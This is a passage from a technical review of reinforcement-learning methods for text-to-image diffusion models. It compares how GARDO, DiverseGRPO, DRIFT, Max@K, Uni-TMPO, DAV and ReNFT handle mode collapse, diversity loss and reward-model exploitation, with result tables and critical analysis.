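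The diversity term had a much larger effect. On GenEval, it raised diversity from 19.98 to 24.95, which is above the base model's score, and raised HPSv3 from 8.61 to 9.27. The diversity score uses the same DINOv3 features as the training signal, so it is not independent evidence. The aesthetic predictor and ImageReward control the gate, so they aren't fully held out either. PickScore, CLIP and HPSv3 are therefore the cleaner tests of quality, and on GenEval two of the three ended below the base model.

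The KL penalty, by contrast, improved every held-out quality score and kept diversity almost unchanged, but it achieved only 56% of plain GRPO's gain on GenEval. At 2,000 steps, GARDO was better at drawing the requested objects (0.95 against 0.81), while the model with the ordinary penalty had the higher HPSv3 (10.17 against 9.27), so which is preferable depends on what users need.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing which images to penalise. The ordinary penalty had a weight of 0.01 on every image, while GARDO's had a weight of 0.04 on about a tenth of them, which averages 0.004 per image. GARDO's moving reference weakens the penalty further. He and colleagues didn't test an ordinary penalty of 0.004, so some of GARDO's speed may come from penalising less.

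One experiment added the helper models to the reward instead, with 80% of the weight on text recognition and 10% on each helper. The model learned to draw text much more slowly than with GARDO.

A counting test shows that a strong penalty can make it harder for a model to learn new abilities. He et al. trained for 2,000 steps on prompts for one to nine objects, then tested on prompts for ten and eleven, which the base model almost never got right.

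| | 1–9 objects (trained) | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The weaker penalty lowered accuracy on the trained counts but barely changed it on the new, larger ones. Some of the unpenalised model's gain on the trained counts apparently didn't transfer.

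### Would an ordinary penalty catch up?

The model with the ordinary penalty was still behind at 2,000 steps, which took about 27 hours on eight GPUs. Longer training might have closed the gap. Flow-GRPO provides some evidence for this, because its penalised run reached 0.95 with the same base model and GenEval task. The next table shows how much each model's DrawBench scores changed from the base model's scores in the same paper, because the two papers measured slightly different starting values.

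| Run, each ending at 0.95 on GenEval | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (Liu and colleagues) | −0.46 | −0.43 | −1.18 |
| KL penalty (Liu and colleagues) | −0.14 | +0.16 | +0.03 |
| No penalty (He and colleagues) | −0.27 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| GARDO (He and colleagues) | +0.02 | +0.12 | −0.06 |

On these three scores, an ordinary KL penalty did about as well as GARDO once training with it reached the same GenEval score. GARDO was better on the aesthetic predictor and slightly worse on the other two. GARDO's main advantage with GRPO may therefore be speed. Liu and colleagues didn't report HPSv3 or a diversity score for this run, so GARDO could still be ahead on those.

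The two ordinary penalties weren't equally strong, either. Liu and colleagues used a weight of 0.04 but kept the division by the standard deviation, which weakens the penalty relative to the reward. If scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.25, their 0.04 has the same effect as He and colleagues' 0.01. As more images in a group satisfy the checker, the standard deviation falls and the penalty weakens further, which may partly explain how the model reached 0.95.

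He and colleagues also tested both approaches with DiffusionNFT, an algorithm that trains the velocity directly without computing step probabilities. In that test, they let the run with the ordinary penalty continue.

| DiffusionNFT on GenEval | Steps | GenEval (proxy) | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
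| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 4.23 | 0.62 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 4.87 | 1.14 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 4.55 | 0.89 | 10.04 | 13.70 |
| GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 5.23 | 1.10 | 12.17 | 14.57 |

With three times as much training, the ordinary penalty closed most of the gap on GenEval, but its quality scores fell. GARDO did better on every measure in a third of the steps. The HPSv3 score at 400 steps was therefore high partly because training had not yet optimized the reward very far, and the same could be true of the 10.17 in the GRPO run.

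Both methods raised HPSv3 above the base model's score, but neither prevented mode collapse here. Diversity fell by a third under GARDO and by slightly more under the ordinary penalty. GARDO's diversity term evidently works much better with some algorithms than with others.

### Training only the starting noise

A more drastic limit is to leave the generator frozen and change only the noise it starts from. The LeNO method in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) trains a separate network to do this. It suits generators that produce an image in one or a few deterministic steps, where ordinary policy gradients have hardly any sampling path to train on.

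For a prompt $c$ and starting noise $z$, the network predicts a correction $\mu_\theta(z,c)$. LeNO adds this correction and a little fresh noise to $z$, then rescales the result to its original length:

$$z'=\|z\|\,\frac{z+\eta\,\mu_\theta(z,c)+\sigma\epsilon}{\|z+\eta\,\mu_\theta(z,c)+\sigma\epsilon\|},\qquad\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

During training, the method generates images from 32 versions of the fresh noise around the same $z$, scores them, and updates the correction with GRPO. At generation time, one correction is enough.

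The KL penalty here is very simple. Kim and colleagues prove that the corrected noise differs from ordinary random noise by at most

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le\frac{\eta^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\,\|\mu_\theta(z,c)\|^2,$$

so penalising the squared length of the correction is enough. Because the generator is a fixed function of the noise, the distribution of finished images can't diverge from the original by more than this either. Freezing the generator doesn't rule out collapse by itself, since a strong enough correction could send every starting noise to the same place.

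They trained SDXL-Turbo on three rewards separately and compared variety on 100 new prompts with eight images each, after 800 steps.

| Training reward | Gain in that reward | LPIPS diversity kept | DINO diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.117 → 6.180 | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| PickScore | 21.861 → 22.331 | 101.2% | 99.5% |
| ImageReward | 0.971 → 1.198 | 104.9% | 105.5% |

Training on any one reward raised the other two and two further measures of image quality, so there is no sign of reward hacking. But the aesthetic score rose by only 0.06 on a ten-point scale. When Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same predictor with DDPO, the score rose by 1.43 and diversity fell by about a quarter. A model that has barely moved would be expected to keep 99% of its variety, so these figures don't show that LeNO would preserve variety at the rewards other methods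 reach.

The PickScore result is more informative. A gain of 0.47 with almost no loss of variety is a real improvement, although Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty gained 1.19 on a different model and different prompts.

The strength of the penalty mattered here too. With ImageReward as the reward, the gain was 0.19 without a penalty, 0.25 at a weight of 0.01, 0.14 at 0.1 and 0.01 at 1.0. A weak penalty may help learning rather than slow it, but the first two figures are each uncertain by about 0.1, so the difference between them could be chance.

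Freezing the generator also limits what training can achieve, because LeNO can only make the generator's existing images more or less common. Choosing the best of 800 images from the unchanged SDXL-Turbo gave an average aesthetic score of 5.71, compared with 5.46 for a single image from LeNO, but required far more computation per image. When Kim and colleagues trained another fast generator, SANA-Sprint, on a mixture of four rewards, its GenEval score rose from 0.67 to 0.70, and its score for placing objects correctly rose only from 0.40 to 0.41. GenEval wasn't part of the reward, so these results aren't directly comparable with the 0.95 that GARDO and Flow-GRPO reached by training on it directly.

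## Rewarding variety and sampling in proportion to reward

Keeping a model close to its starting point preserves variety only as a side effect. The reward still scores each image separately, so a portrait gets the same score whether it is the only one of its kind or the twentieth copy, and scoring single images more accurately can't change this.

A reward can favour variety only if it depends on the other images in the group or on how often the model produces that kind of image. If the reward for each kind falls as that kind becomes more common, the leading mode loses its advantage as it grows, and the replicator equation can converge to a mixture. GARDO does a mild version of this by weighting each image's advantage by the distance to its nearest neighbour.

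### A bonus for small clusters

DiverseGRPO adds a bonus for images that belong to a small cluster. For each prompt, Liu, Huang and colleagues compute the DreamSim distance $d_{ij}$ between every pair of images and convert it to a similarity, $\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma^2)$. Spectral clustering then treats the images as a network, with strong links between similar ones, and divides the network where the links are weakest. An image with quality score $Q$, in a cluster of $n$ out of $N$ images, receives

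$$R=Q+\beta\sqrt{N/n},\qquad \beta=0.7.$$

Suppose a group of 24 portraits has 20 close-ups and 4 side views. The square root is $\sqrt{24/20}=1.10$ for a close-up and $\sqrt{24/4}=2.45$ for a side view, so the bonuses after weighting are 0.77 and 1.71. If all 24 images have the same quality, every advantage would be zero without the bonus, but with it each side view gets an advantage of +2.24 and each close-up gets −0.45.

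The bonus also changes the result of training. Under plain reward maximisation, a mode whose quality is 0.1 higher than another's would eventually take over. With the bonus, assuming the clustering identifies both modes correctly, the two earn the same total when their shares are about 55% and 45%, and neither grows any further. This balance depends on the scale of $Q$. Liu, Huang and colleagues report PickScores on a scale where their trained models average about 0.88, and on that scale a difference of 0.94 between two bonuses would outweigh almost any difference in quality.

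### Why the early steps get the penalty

DiverseGRPO also applies a penalty to the early denoising steps. To find out when variety arises, Liu, Huang and colleagues generated sets of images that shared a latent up to a chosen step and then separated. The later the images separated, the more alike they were. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the total change in DreamSim diversity.

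The usual KL penalty is weakest in these steps, because it divides by the variance of the sampler's noise. DiverseGRPO drops the division and uses

$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\,\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

for the first four steps, with no penalty afterwards. (The paper calls this a Wasserstein constraint, because for two normal distributions with equal variance the squared Wasserstein distance is the squared distance between their means.) Training used 10 steps per image for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 6 for FLUX, so on FLUX the penalty covers most of the path.

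Each cell below gives the score for Flow-GRPO, then for DiverseGRPO. FID here measures the distance from the base model's images, so a lower score means the images have changed less.

| | SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | FLUX, PickScore | SD 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim diversity | 0.128 → 0.152 | 0.138 → 0.158 | 0.163 → 0.185 |
| FID from base | 56.2 → 43.1 | 68.7 → 62.5 | 34.0 → 29.8 |
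| PickScore | 0.881 → 0.884 | 0.875 → 0.878 | 0.845 → 0.846 |
| ImageReward | 1.365 → 1.401 | 1.350 → 1.396 | 1.304 → 1.324 |
| CLIP text match | 0.328 → 0.334 | 0.320 → 0.327 | 0.331 → 0.334 |

DreamSim diversity rose by 14% to 19%, and no quality score fell. DreamSim also supplies the training signal, but FID, which uses different features, improved too. The early penalty helped on its own, and adding the bonus helped further.

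However, the baseline had no KL penalty. Liu, Huang and colleagues left it out because it slowed the gain in quality so much that they considered a direct comparison infeasible. A KL penalty preserved most of the variety in Tan and colleagues' FLUX experiments, so the results against this baseline show an improvement only over training without that protection.

They also don't show how much of the original variety survives. *ReNFT* (Bao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) later compared the methods with the model before reinforcement learning. With PickScore as the reward, DreamSim diversity was 0.242 for the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 0.122 after Flow-GRPO and 0.163 after DiverseGRPO. DiverseGRPO therefore prevented about a third of the diversity loss that occurred under Flow-GRPO. With GenEval as the reward, it prevented only 13%, although it reached a higher GenEval score than Flow-GRPO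 (0.87 against 0.80).

### Changing the samples and the prompt as well

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, propose a method called DRIFT, which makes three changes to GRPO.

DRIFT generates twice as many images as the update needs and keeps the half whose rewards are closest together. This removes images with unusually high or low rewards, which would otherwise get very large advantages. Selecting images this way gave 9% to 31% more diversity at the same reward than choosing images whose rewards differ widely.

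DRIFT adds random noise to the numerical representation of the prompt, with more noise in the early denoising steps than in the later ones. Adding the noise during training increased diversity by 3% to 15% at the same reward. Adding it only when generating test images had no noticeable effect, so the benefit comes from training on a wider range of images.

**Rewarding difference within the group.** Each image also earns a bonus $d(x_0)$ for how much it differs from the others in its group, measured with DreamSim. Liu, Li and colleagues derive the bonus from potential-based reward shaping, a technique that gives an agent extra reward for moving to a better state. At each denoising step the extra reward is $\gamma d(s_{t+1})-d(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the current state and $\gamma$ a discount factor. Over a whole path of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

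$$\gamma^T d(x_0)-d(x_T)=\gamma^T d(x_0),$$

since they set the diversity of the starting noise to zero.

This bonus changes the optimal policy, although they present a theorem that it doesn't. The standard result requires the potential $d$ to be zero at the end of every path, whereas here it equals the diversity of the finished image. With $\gamma=1$ and a weight of 1, an image with reward 0.9 and diversity 0.5 therefore scores higher than one with reward 1.0 and diversity 0.1. The bonus has to change the optimum to prevent collapse there, because the original optimum is the collapsed one.

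The paper's main comparison covers several of the methods discussed so far. These are its results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| | Reward | DreamSim | CLIP diversity | Recall | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.173 | 0.647 | 0.213 | 1.000 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 0.735 | 0.376 | 0.097 | 0.069 | 36.2 |
| GRPO + KL penalty | 0.741 | 0.401 | 0.109 | 0.083 | 39.1 |
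| GARDO | 0.854 | 0.444 | 0.118 | 0.139 | 43.1 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.859 | 0.440 | 0.114 | 0.127 | 42.6 |
| DRIFT | 0.913 | 0.469 | 0.124 | 0.172 | 44.0 |

DRIFT has the highest reward and the most variety of the trained models. The paper's largest headline gain, 81%, is DRIFT's average improvement in recall over five other methods. DRIFT's advantage over GARDO, the most varied of the five in this comparison, is 24% in recall, 6% in DreamSim distance and 2% in the Vendi score.

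All these methods still lost much of the base model's diversity. DRIFT's Vendi score was 61% of the base model's, and its recall was 0.17, so its images covered only about a sixth of the base model's range. The ranking of the methods also depends on the reward. With HPSv2 as the reward, GARDO and DiverseGRPO had lower Vendi scores (31.7 and 31.5) than plain GRPO (33.8), while DRIFT reached 39.0.

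### Scoring a whole set

Instead of adding a bonus to each image's score, training can score the set directly. The method of Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, starts from a list of the $D$ kinds of image that the developer wants, such as colours or styles. A separate score $r_d$ measures how well an image represents kind $d$. A set of $k$ images earns

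$$G_k=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\ \max_{i\le k}\, r_d(x_i).$$

For each kind, only the best example counts. A second excellent photograph adds almost nothing, while the first woodcut adds a whole point.

A KL penalty would leave the earlier lighthouse model at 95% photographs and 5% woodcuts. If every image belongs to exactly one kind and kind $d$ has probability $q_d$, a set of $k$ images contains on average

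$$\sum_d\big[1-(1-q_d)^k\big]$$

different kinds. For two lighthouses this is $0.9975+0.0975=1.095$, and an even split would raise it to 1.5. Onoda and colleagues prove that equal shares are the unique optimum for any $k$ above 1. When $k=1$, the sum is always 1 and the objective is indifferent to variety, which is the problem with single-image scoring in its simplest form.

During training, an image gets credit for each kind based on how much it improves on the best of the others, averaged over many small subsets of the group. An image that only repeats what the others cover gets a negative advantage.

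Onoda and colleagues tested this first with seven colour rewards computed from pixels. For each colour, they took the best score among 12 images generated from the same prompt. These best scores averaged 0.236 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 0.227 after GRPO and 0.370 after their method, MultiMaxPO.

Their main application is broadening the range of people that a model depicts. They trained on prompts about people of unspecified appearance, with five categories of perceived race as the kinds, and tested on 200 occupations with 16 images each. Their fairness score is 1 when the categories are equally common across all prompts and 0 when only one appears. Measured with FairFace, a classifier not used in training, the score rose from 0.49 to 0.77. A GRPO baseline that counts the categories and rewards under-represented ones reached 0.56. PickScore and text match rose slightly. On FLUX, the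 fairness score rose less, from 0.39 to 0.58.

Balance across all prompts is easier to achieve than variety within each one. All five categories appeared in 19% of the 16-image sets, up from 9% for the base model, but a perfectly even generator would reach 86%. The images for many occupations evidently still favour some categories, and these biases partly cancel out in the pooled score. The method also needs a list of kinds and a score for each, and it can't teach the model a kind that the model never samples.

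Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, compare a set of generated images with real photographs and use the negative FID between them as the reward. If the generated images are near-copies of each other, their features vary less, so FID gets worse and the reward falls.

Estimating FID reliably takes about 50,000 images, far too many to generate for every update. Li and colleagues keep a smaller set of generated images, replace a random 1% of it with new ones, and recompute FID. The new images all share the resulting reward. They periodically regenerate the full set with the latest model.

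They tested this on SiT, a model that generates images from ImageNet class labels instead of text prompts. Training on FID for 450 steps lowered it from 8.30 to 5.77. Training the same model on ImageReward, which scores single images, raised FID to 34.26 and produced pictures that resembled one another and had strange rainbow patterns. A model trained on FID should improve on FID, but the same distance computed with DINOv2 features also fell by 28%. To use the FID reward for text-to-image generation, developers would need real images that represent what users want for each kind of prompt. Training a model to match ordinary photographs could also undo the improvements that preference rewards aim for.

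### A target that includes every good image

Another approach is to train the model to produce each image in proportion to its reward. If two modes score 1.0 and 0.9, the model should ideally produce them 53% and 47% of the time, whereas maximising the average reward would give 100% and 0%.

Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, pursue this goal by dividing each reward by how crowded the image's neighbourhood is:

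$$\tilde R_i=\frac{R_i}{\rho_i},\qquad \rho_i=\sum_{j}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|y_i-y_j\|^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

where $y_i$ are the image's DINOv2 features and $h$ sets the size of a neighbourhood. In an ideal version, $\rho$ would be the model's own probability density $p$. The model samples a region in proportion to $p$, and each sample there earns $r/p$, so $p$ cancels and the region's total influence is just $r$. Shekhawat and colleagues prove that this idealised training stops changing the model only when $p$ is proportional to $r$.

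Adding a constant to every reward changes the target shares but not GRPO's advantages. In the example, adding 10 to both scores would make the shares almost equal. Many learned rewards also produce nearly equal shares, because their scores vary little relative to their size. In Tan and colleagues' FLUX run, PickScore averaged 0.226 before training and 0.243 after. Two images with those scores would get target shares of 48% and 52%, so a model that sampled in proportion to raw PickScore would hardly favour the higher-scoring one.

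In a test where an agent moves to a point on a square with four equally rewarding regions, an agent trained with GRPO ended in the same region every time. With density scaling, each region's share was between 24% and 26%. In the image experiment, Shekhawat and colleagues trained a small language model to rewrite the prompt and left the image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, unchanged, so their results don't show whether density scaling protects a generator from mode collapse when the generator itself is being trained.

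One of their rewards combined text match with an exponential of the improvement in aesthetic score. With Qwen3-0.6B as the rewriter and captions from the COCO dataset as prompts, the Vendi score of the images rose from 8.8 under GRPO to 13.0, and PickScore barely changed (20.9 and 20.8). CADS, an existing method that adds noise to the prompt signal during generation and requires no training, reached 12.9 with a slightly higher PickScore and a better text match.

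Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization, or Uni-TMPO, uses an exponential target, which removes the dependence on the zero point. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization*, standardise the rewards in a group and define target shares

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(\beta\tilde R_i)}{\sum_j\exp(\beta\tilde R_j)}.$$

For the four bicycle pictures with scores of 8, 5, 4 and 3, the target shares $q_i$ at $\beta=1$ are 72%, 14.5%, 8.5% and 5%. Uni-TMPO also calculates each picture's share $p_i$ of the group's probability under the current model, and minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$. This makes a picture more likely when $p_i$ is below $q_i$ and less likely when $p_i$ is above $q_i$. GRPO would keep making the first picture more likely indefinitely, while Uni-TMPO is meant to stop when that picture's share reaches 72%.

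This explanation has a gap for flow models. Under a fixed noise schedule, the log-probability of a freshly sampled step depends only on the size of its random noise, which is why step entropy stays constant. At the start of an update, $p_i$ therefore does not indicate whether an image's composition is common or rare. The $p_i$ terms contribute nothing when averaged over the noise, so the first update on each group is an ordinary policy gradient with $q_i$ as the reward. Something else probably contributes to the results, perhaps the limited size of the weights or the way the method builds its groups. The method generates 27 images from one starting noise by branching three ways at each of three steps. These steps are early in the sampling path at first and move later as training proceeds.

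The results on FLUX are good. Each cell gives the score on the training reward, then the diversity measured with DINOv2 features.

| Training reward | Base FLUX | Flow-GRPO | GARDO | Uni-TMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.647, 0.211 | 0.946, 0.198 | 0.926, 0.235 | 0.954, 0.248 |
| Text recognition | 0.591, 0.215 | 0.944, 0.211 | 0.934, 0.231 | 0.951, 0.235 |
| PickScore | 22.60, 0.214 | 24.23, 0.212 | 23.98, 0.209 | 24.30, 0.258 |

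Uni-TMPO had the highest reward and the most variety in all three tasks, and was more varied than the base model. However, Flow-GRPO lost only 1% of its diversity in the PickScore run, compared with about half in Tan and colleagues' experiments with the same model and reward. These runs may therefore have been an easy test of whether Uni-TMPO prevents collapse.

### Searching first, then learning

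Lee and colleagues reach a similar target by searching for good images before each update. Their method, DAV, is a form of expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between inferring hidden quantities (here, the denoising paths that lead to good images) and refitting a model to them.

In the search phase, DAV draws several candidates for the next latent at each step, predicts the finished image each would lead to, and favours candidates whose predicted images have a high reward. In the learning phase, it trains the model to reproduce the paths found in the search. A discount makes the predicted reward count for very little in the early steps, so the composition depends mostly on the current model. This has a similar effect to DiverseGRPO's early penalty.

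They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic predictor with 40 simple animal prompts.

| | Aesthetic (proxy) | LPIPS diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS (search only) | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

DAV reached a much higher proxy reward than the other trained models while losing less variety, and ImageReward didn't fall. The diversity figures average over all pairs of images, including pairs from different prompts, but DAV also kept more variety among images from the same prompt. The search seems essential, because replacing it with a simple reweighting of the model's own samples didn't raise the aesthetic score.

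DAV's target, however, changes each round. Each search starts from the updated model and favours high rewards again, so the preference for high rewards compounds, as in any repeated reweighting. The KL penalty keeps the model close to the original, which is consistent with the higher diversity and lower reward seen when the penalty is used.

Searching also takes a lot of computation. DAV searches during training, so users can generate images at the normal speed. DAS, an earlier method, leaves the model unchanged and searches every time someone requests an image. DAS lost no measurable variety here and matched DRaFT's reward.

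### Repairing a model that has already collapsed

A collapsed model rarely produces its lost modes, so Bao and colleagues take examples of them from the original model. They argue that reward training mostly suppresses these modes rather than deleting them.

ReNFT starts from a collapsed model trained with DiffusionNFT and runs for 50 steps. It first generates images from an empty prompt, which reveal the look the model now produces regardless of the request. It then selects prompts whose meaning is furthest from that look. For each prompt and starting noise, it generates two images. One uses the original model at every third denoising step, while the other uses the trained model with an empty prompt at every third step, which brings out the learned bias. Training then moves the model towards the image that scores higher on the original reward and away from the other.

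| | PickScore run: PickScore | PickScore run: DreamSim | GenEval run: GenEval | GenEval run: DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.73 | 0.242 | 0.654 | 0.339 |
| DiffusionNFT | 23.51 | 0.119 | 0.946 | 0.149 |
| ReNFT | 23.26 | 0.189 | 0.937 | 0.231 |

Bao and colleagues report that ReNFT kept 98.9% of the PickScore and 99.0% of the GenEval score, while DreamSim diversity rose by 58.8% in the PickScore run and 55.0% in the GenEval run. The 98.9% overstates how much of the PickScore improvement remained, because the untrained model already scores 21.73. ReNFT kept 86% of the 1.78 points gained in training, and 97% of the GenEval gain. It restored only 57% of the diversity lost in the PickScore run and 43% of that lost in the GenEval run.

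The gain in diversity may also be temporary. In the PickScore run, diversity peaked around step 35, then declined as the two kinds of generated image became more alike and the reward's earlier preferences returned. When Bao and colleagues replaced the selected prompts with random ones, diversity rose briefly and then fell below its starting level.

### Can a model hack the diversity bonus?

An image can be unusual because it is broken, so rewarding unusual images could teach the model to produce broken ones. Suppose a group contains 20 good close-ups, 3 good side views and one garbled face. Under DiverseGRPO, the garbled face gets a bonus of $0.7\sqrt{24}=3.43$ and each close-up gets 0.77, so the garbled face's quality score would have to be 2.66 lower than a close-up's to cancel the difference. Under density scaling, if good images have a reward of 1 and the garbled face has a reward of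 0.3, each close-up gets $1/20=0.05$ and the garbled face gets 0.3.

DiverseGRPO's only protections against bad images are the quality score and the square root, which limits how much reward a lone image can get. ImageReward and CLIP text-match scores rose in all three of its experiments, which is some evidence that bad images didn't come to dominate. But reward models often miss artifacts, and the paper didn't include a human study.

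Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or poor images can earn exaggerated diversity rewards, so DRIFT caps the reward. In their tests, a moderate cap made training more stable than a loose one but had little effect on the final results. In their main comparison, they measured quality only with the training reward. They also computed FID against the base model's images, and the score improved slightly on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and worsened slightly on version 1.5. None of these measurements directly tests whether the cap keeps out noisy or poor images.

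Density scaling has a stricter safeguard, a gate that gives zero reward to any image whose CLIP text match is 0.2 or lower. The results suggest that the model learned to exploit it. When passing the gate was the only thing that counted, the Vendi score on COCO prompts doubled from 9.5 to 20.1, but the average text match fell from 0.26 to 0.22, just above the threshold. PickScore fell from 21.2 to 20.3. Shekhawat and colleagues also tried five neighbourhood sizes, and the more varied the images were, the worse they matched the prompt. Some of the added variety therefore comes from images that follow the prompt less closely.

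Max@K rewards an image only if it is the best example of a kind on the list, so being odd isn't enough. Onoda and colleagues also multiplied each colour score by PickScore, so an ugly picture with the right colour earns less. A model could still exploit the scores that define the kinds. When the researchers increased $k$ beyond the number of categories in the race experiment, the fairness score kept rising when measured with the CLIP reward but levelled off under the two evaluators that training didn't use, so they chose the smaller $k$.

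Comparing a set of generated images with real photographs also penalises broken images, since their features differ from those of real photographs. The fall in the DINOv2 distance suggests that SiT didn't just exploit flaws in the Inception network used to compute FID.

One of Bao and colleagues' failed variants shows most clearly that diversity scores can mislead. When they used the original model or the empty prompt at every second step instead of every third, colours and contrast became abnormal and the reward collapsed, but measured diversity rose because the images were degenerate. The standard version kept ImageReward at 1.41, close to the 1.44 of the model it repaired.

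Uni-TMPO and DAV give no bonus for unusual images, so a garbled image with a low reward gets a low target share. Both are still vulnerable to ordinary reward hacking. For example, at $\beta=1$, if an image's reward is one standard deviation too high, Uni-TMPO's target makes that image 2.7 times as likely, relative to the others, as it should be.

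## Correcting the reward

A KL penalty or a diversity bonus does not correct errors in the reward model. If the reward model scores glossy skin too highly, training still moves the generator toward glossy skin, as far as the penalty or bonus allows. Changing the score addresses the cause more directly, unless the new score has errors that training can exploit just as easily.

Switching to a different preference model mostly changes which artifacts appear. *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026) reports that DanceGRPO produced abnormal lighting and harsh local contrast with HPSv2.1 as the reward, and dark tones and blurry boundaries with PickScore. The paper's own method reached slightly lower rewards than DanceGRPO, but people preferred its images in 68% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the question they were asked.

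### Adding rewards together

Developers often add a second reward to restrain the first, as DanceGRPO did with HPS and CLIP. If reward $k$ overrates an image by $E_k$ and has weight $w_k$, with the weights summing to one, the combined reward overrates it by

$$E=\sum_k w_kE_k.$$

Averaging several rewards partly cancels the errors that differ between them. If $K$ rewards each have error variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance $\sigma^2\big(\rho+(1-\rho)/K\big)$. At $\rho=0.5$, averaging two rewards removes a quarter of the variance, and averaging more can't remove more than half. Preference models are often built on the same networks and trained on similar human choices, so their errors are probably correlated.

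Summing rewards also can't correct a flaw that none of them penalises. These three pairs come from Hong and colleagues' test of clean and damaged images. Each cell gives the clean image's score, then the damaged image's score.

| Prompt | HPS | Grounding DINO | ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair | 0.329, 0.336 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.75, 0.27 |
| A wooden table and a fabric hat | 0.288, 0.289 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.91, 0.35 |
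| A bird above scissors | 0.280, 0.299 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.84, 0.48 |

HPS scores the damaged image slightly higher each time, and Grounding DINO gives both images the same score. Any sum of the two with positive weights is therefore higher for the damaged image. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that training on both rewards together gave steadier gains but left the warped objects and most of the over-saturation.

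Combining rewards helps when one penalises what another encourages. Wang and colleagues trained FLUX with Flow-GRPO and tested it on UniGenBench, their benchmark of 600 prompts, with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge. Training on HPSv2 alone lowered the score for following a requested style from 83.9 to 75.2, and adding CLIP raised it to 84.9. The images still showed some reward hacking.

A reward can fall during training even when it is part of the sum being maximized. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on FLUX, DanceGRPO lowered CLIP's text-match score from 0.315 to 0.293 when trained on HPS alone, and to 0.286 when trained on HPS and CLIP together. Flow-GRPO with the same two rewards kept the score at 0.317. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) reports a similar decline with three video rewards, where DanceGRPO improved motion and text match but slightly lowered visual quality,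 from 3.448 to 3.412. The objective is only the total, so a large gain in one reward can outweigh a loss in another.

### A reward for images without artifacts

Hong and colleagues' answer is to add a reward for the missing property. ArtifactReward asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an existing vision-language model, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the score:

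$$R_{\text{artifact}}=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

An automatic procedure uses about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question without retraining the vision-language model. It starts from a one-line question and collects the images that the model gets wrong. A language model then generates possible reasons for the errors and rewrites the question to address them. The procedure keeps the versions that best fit the labels and repeats these steps. One resulting prompt mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

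In the paired test, ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of 202 pairs and tied in two, for an accuracy of 80%. ImageReward, the best of the existing rewards, reached 68%. If the images used to tune the question overlap with the test pairs, 80% is somewhat too high, although rewording one question leaves much less room for overfitting than training a network would.

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of their training runs on Janus-Pro and to T2I-R1, which already combines four rewards. Each cell below shows GPT-4o's score for the images on the WISE benchmark without ArtifactReward, then with it.

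| Other rewards | 1B: realism | 1B: aesthetic | 7B: realism | 7B: aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| Prompt-matching model | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |
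| T2I-R1 (four rewards) | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.673 → 0.600 |

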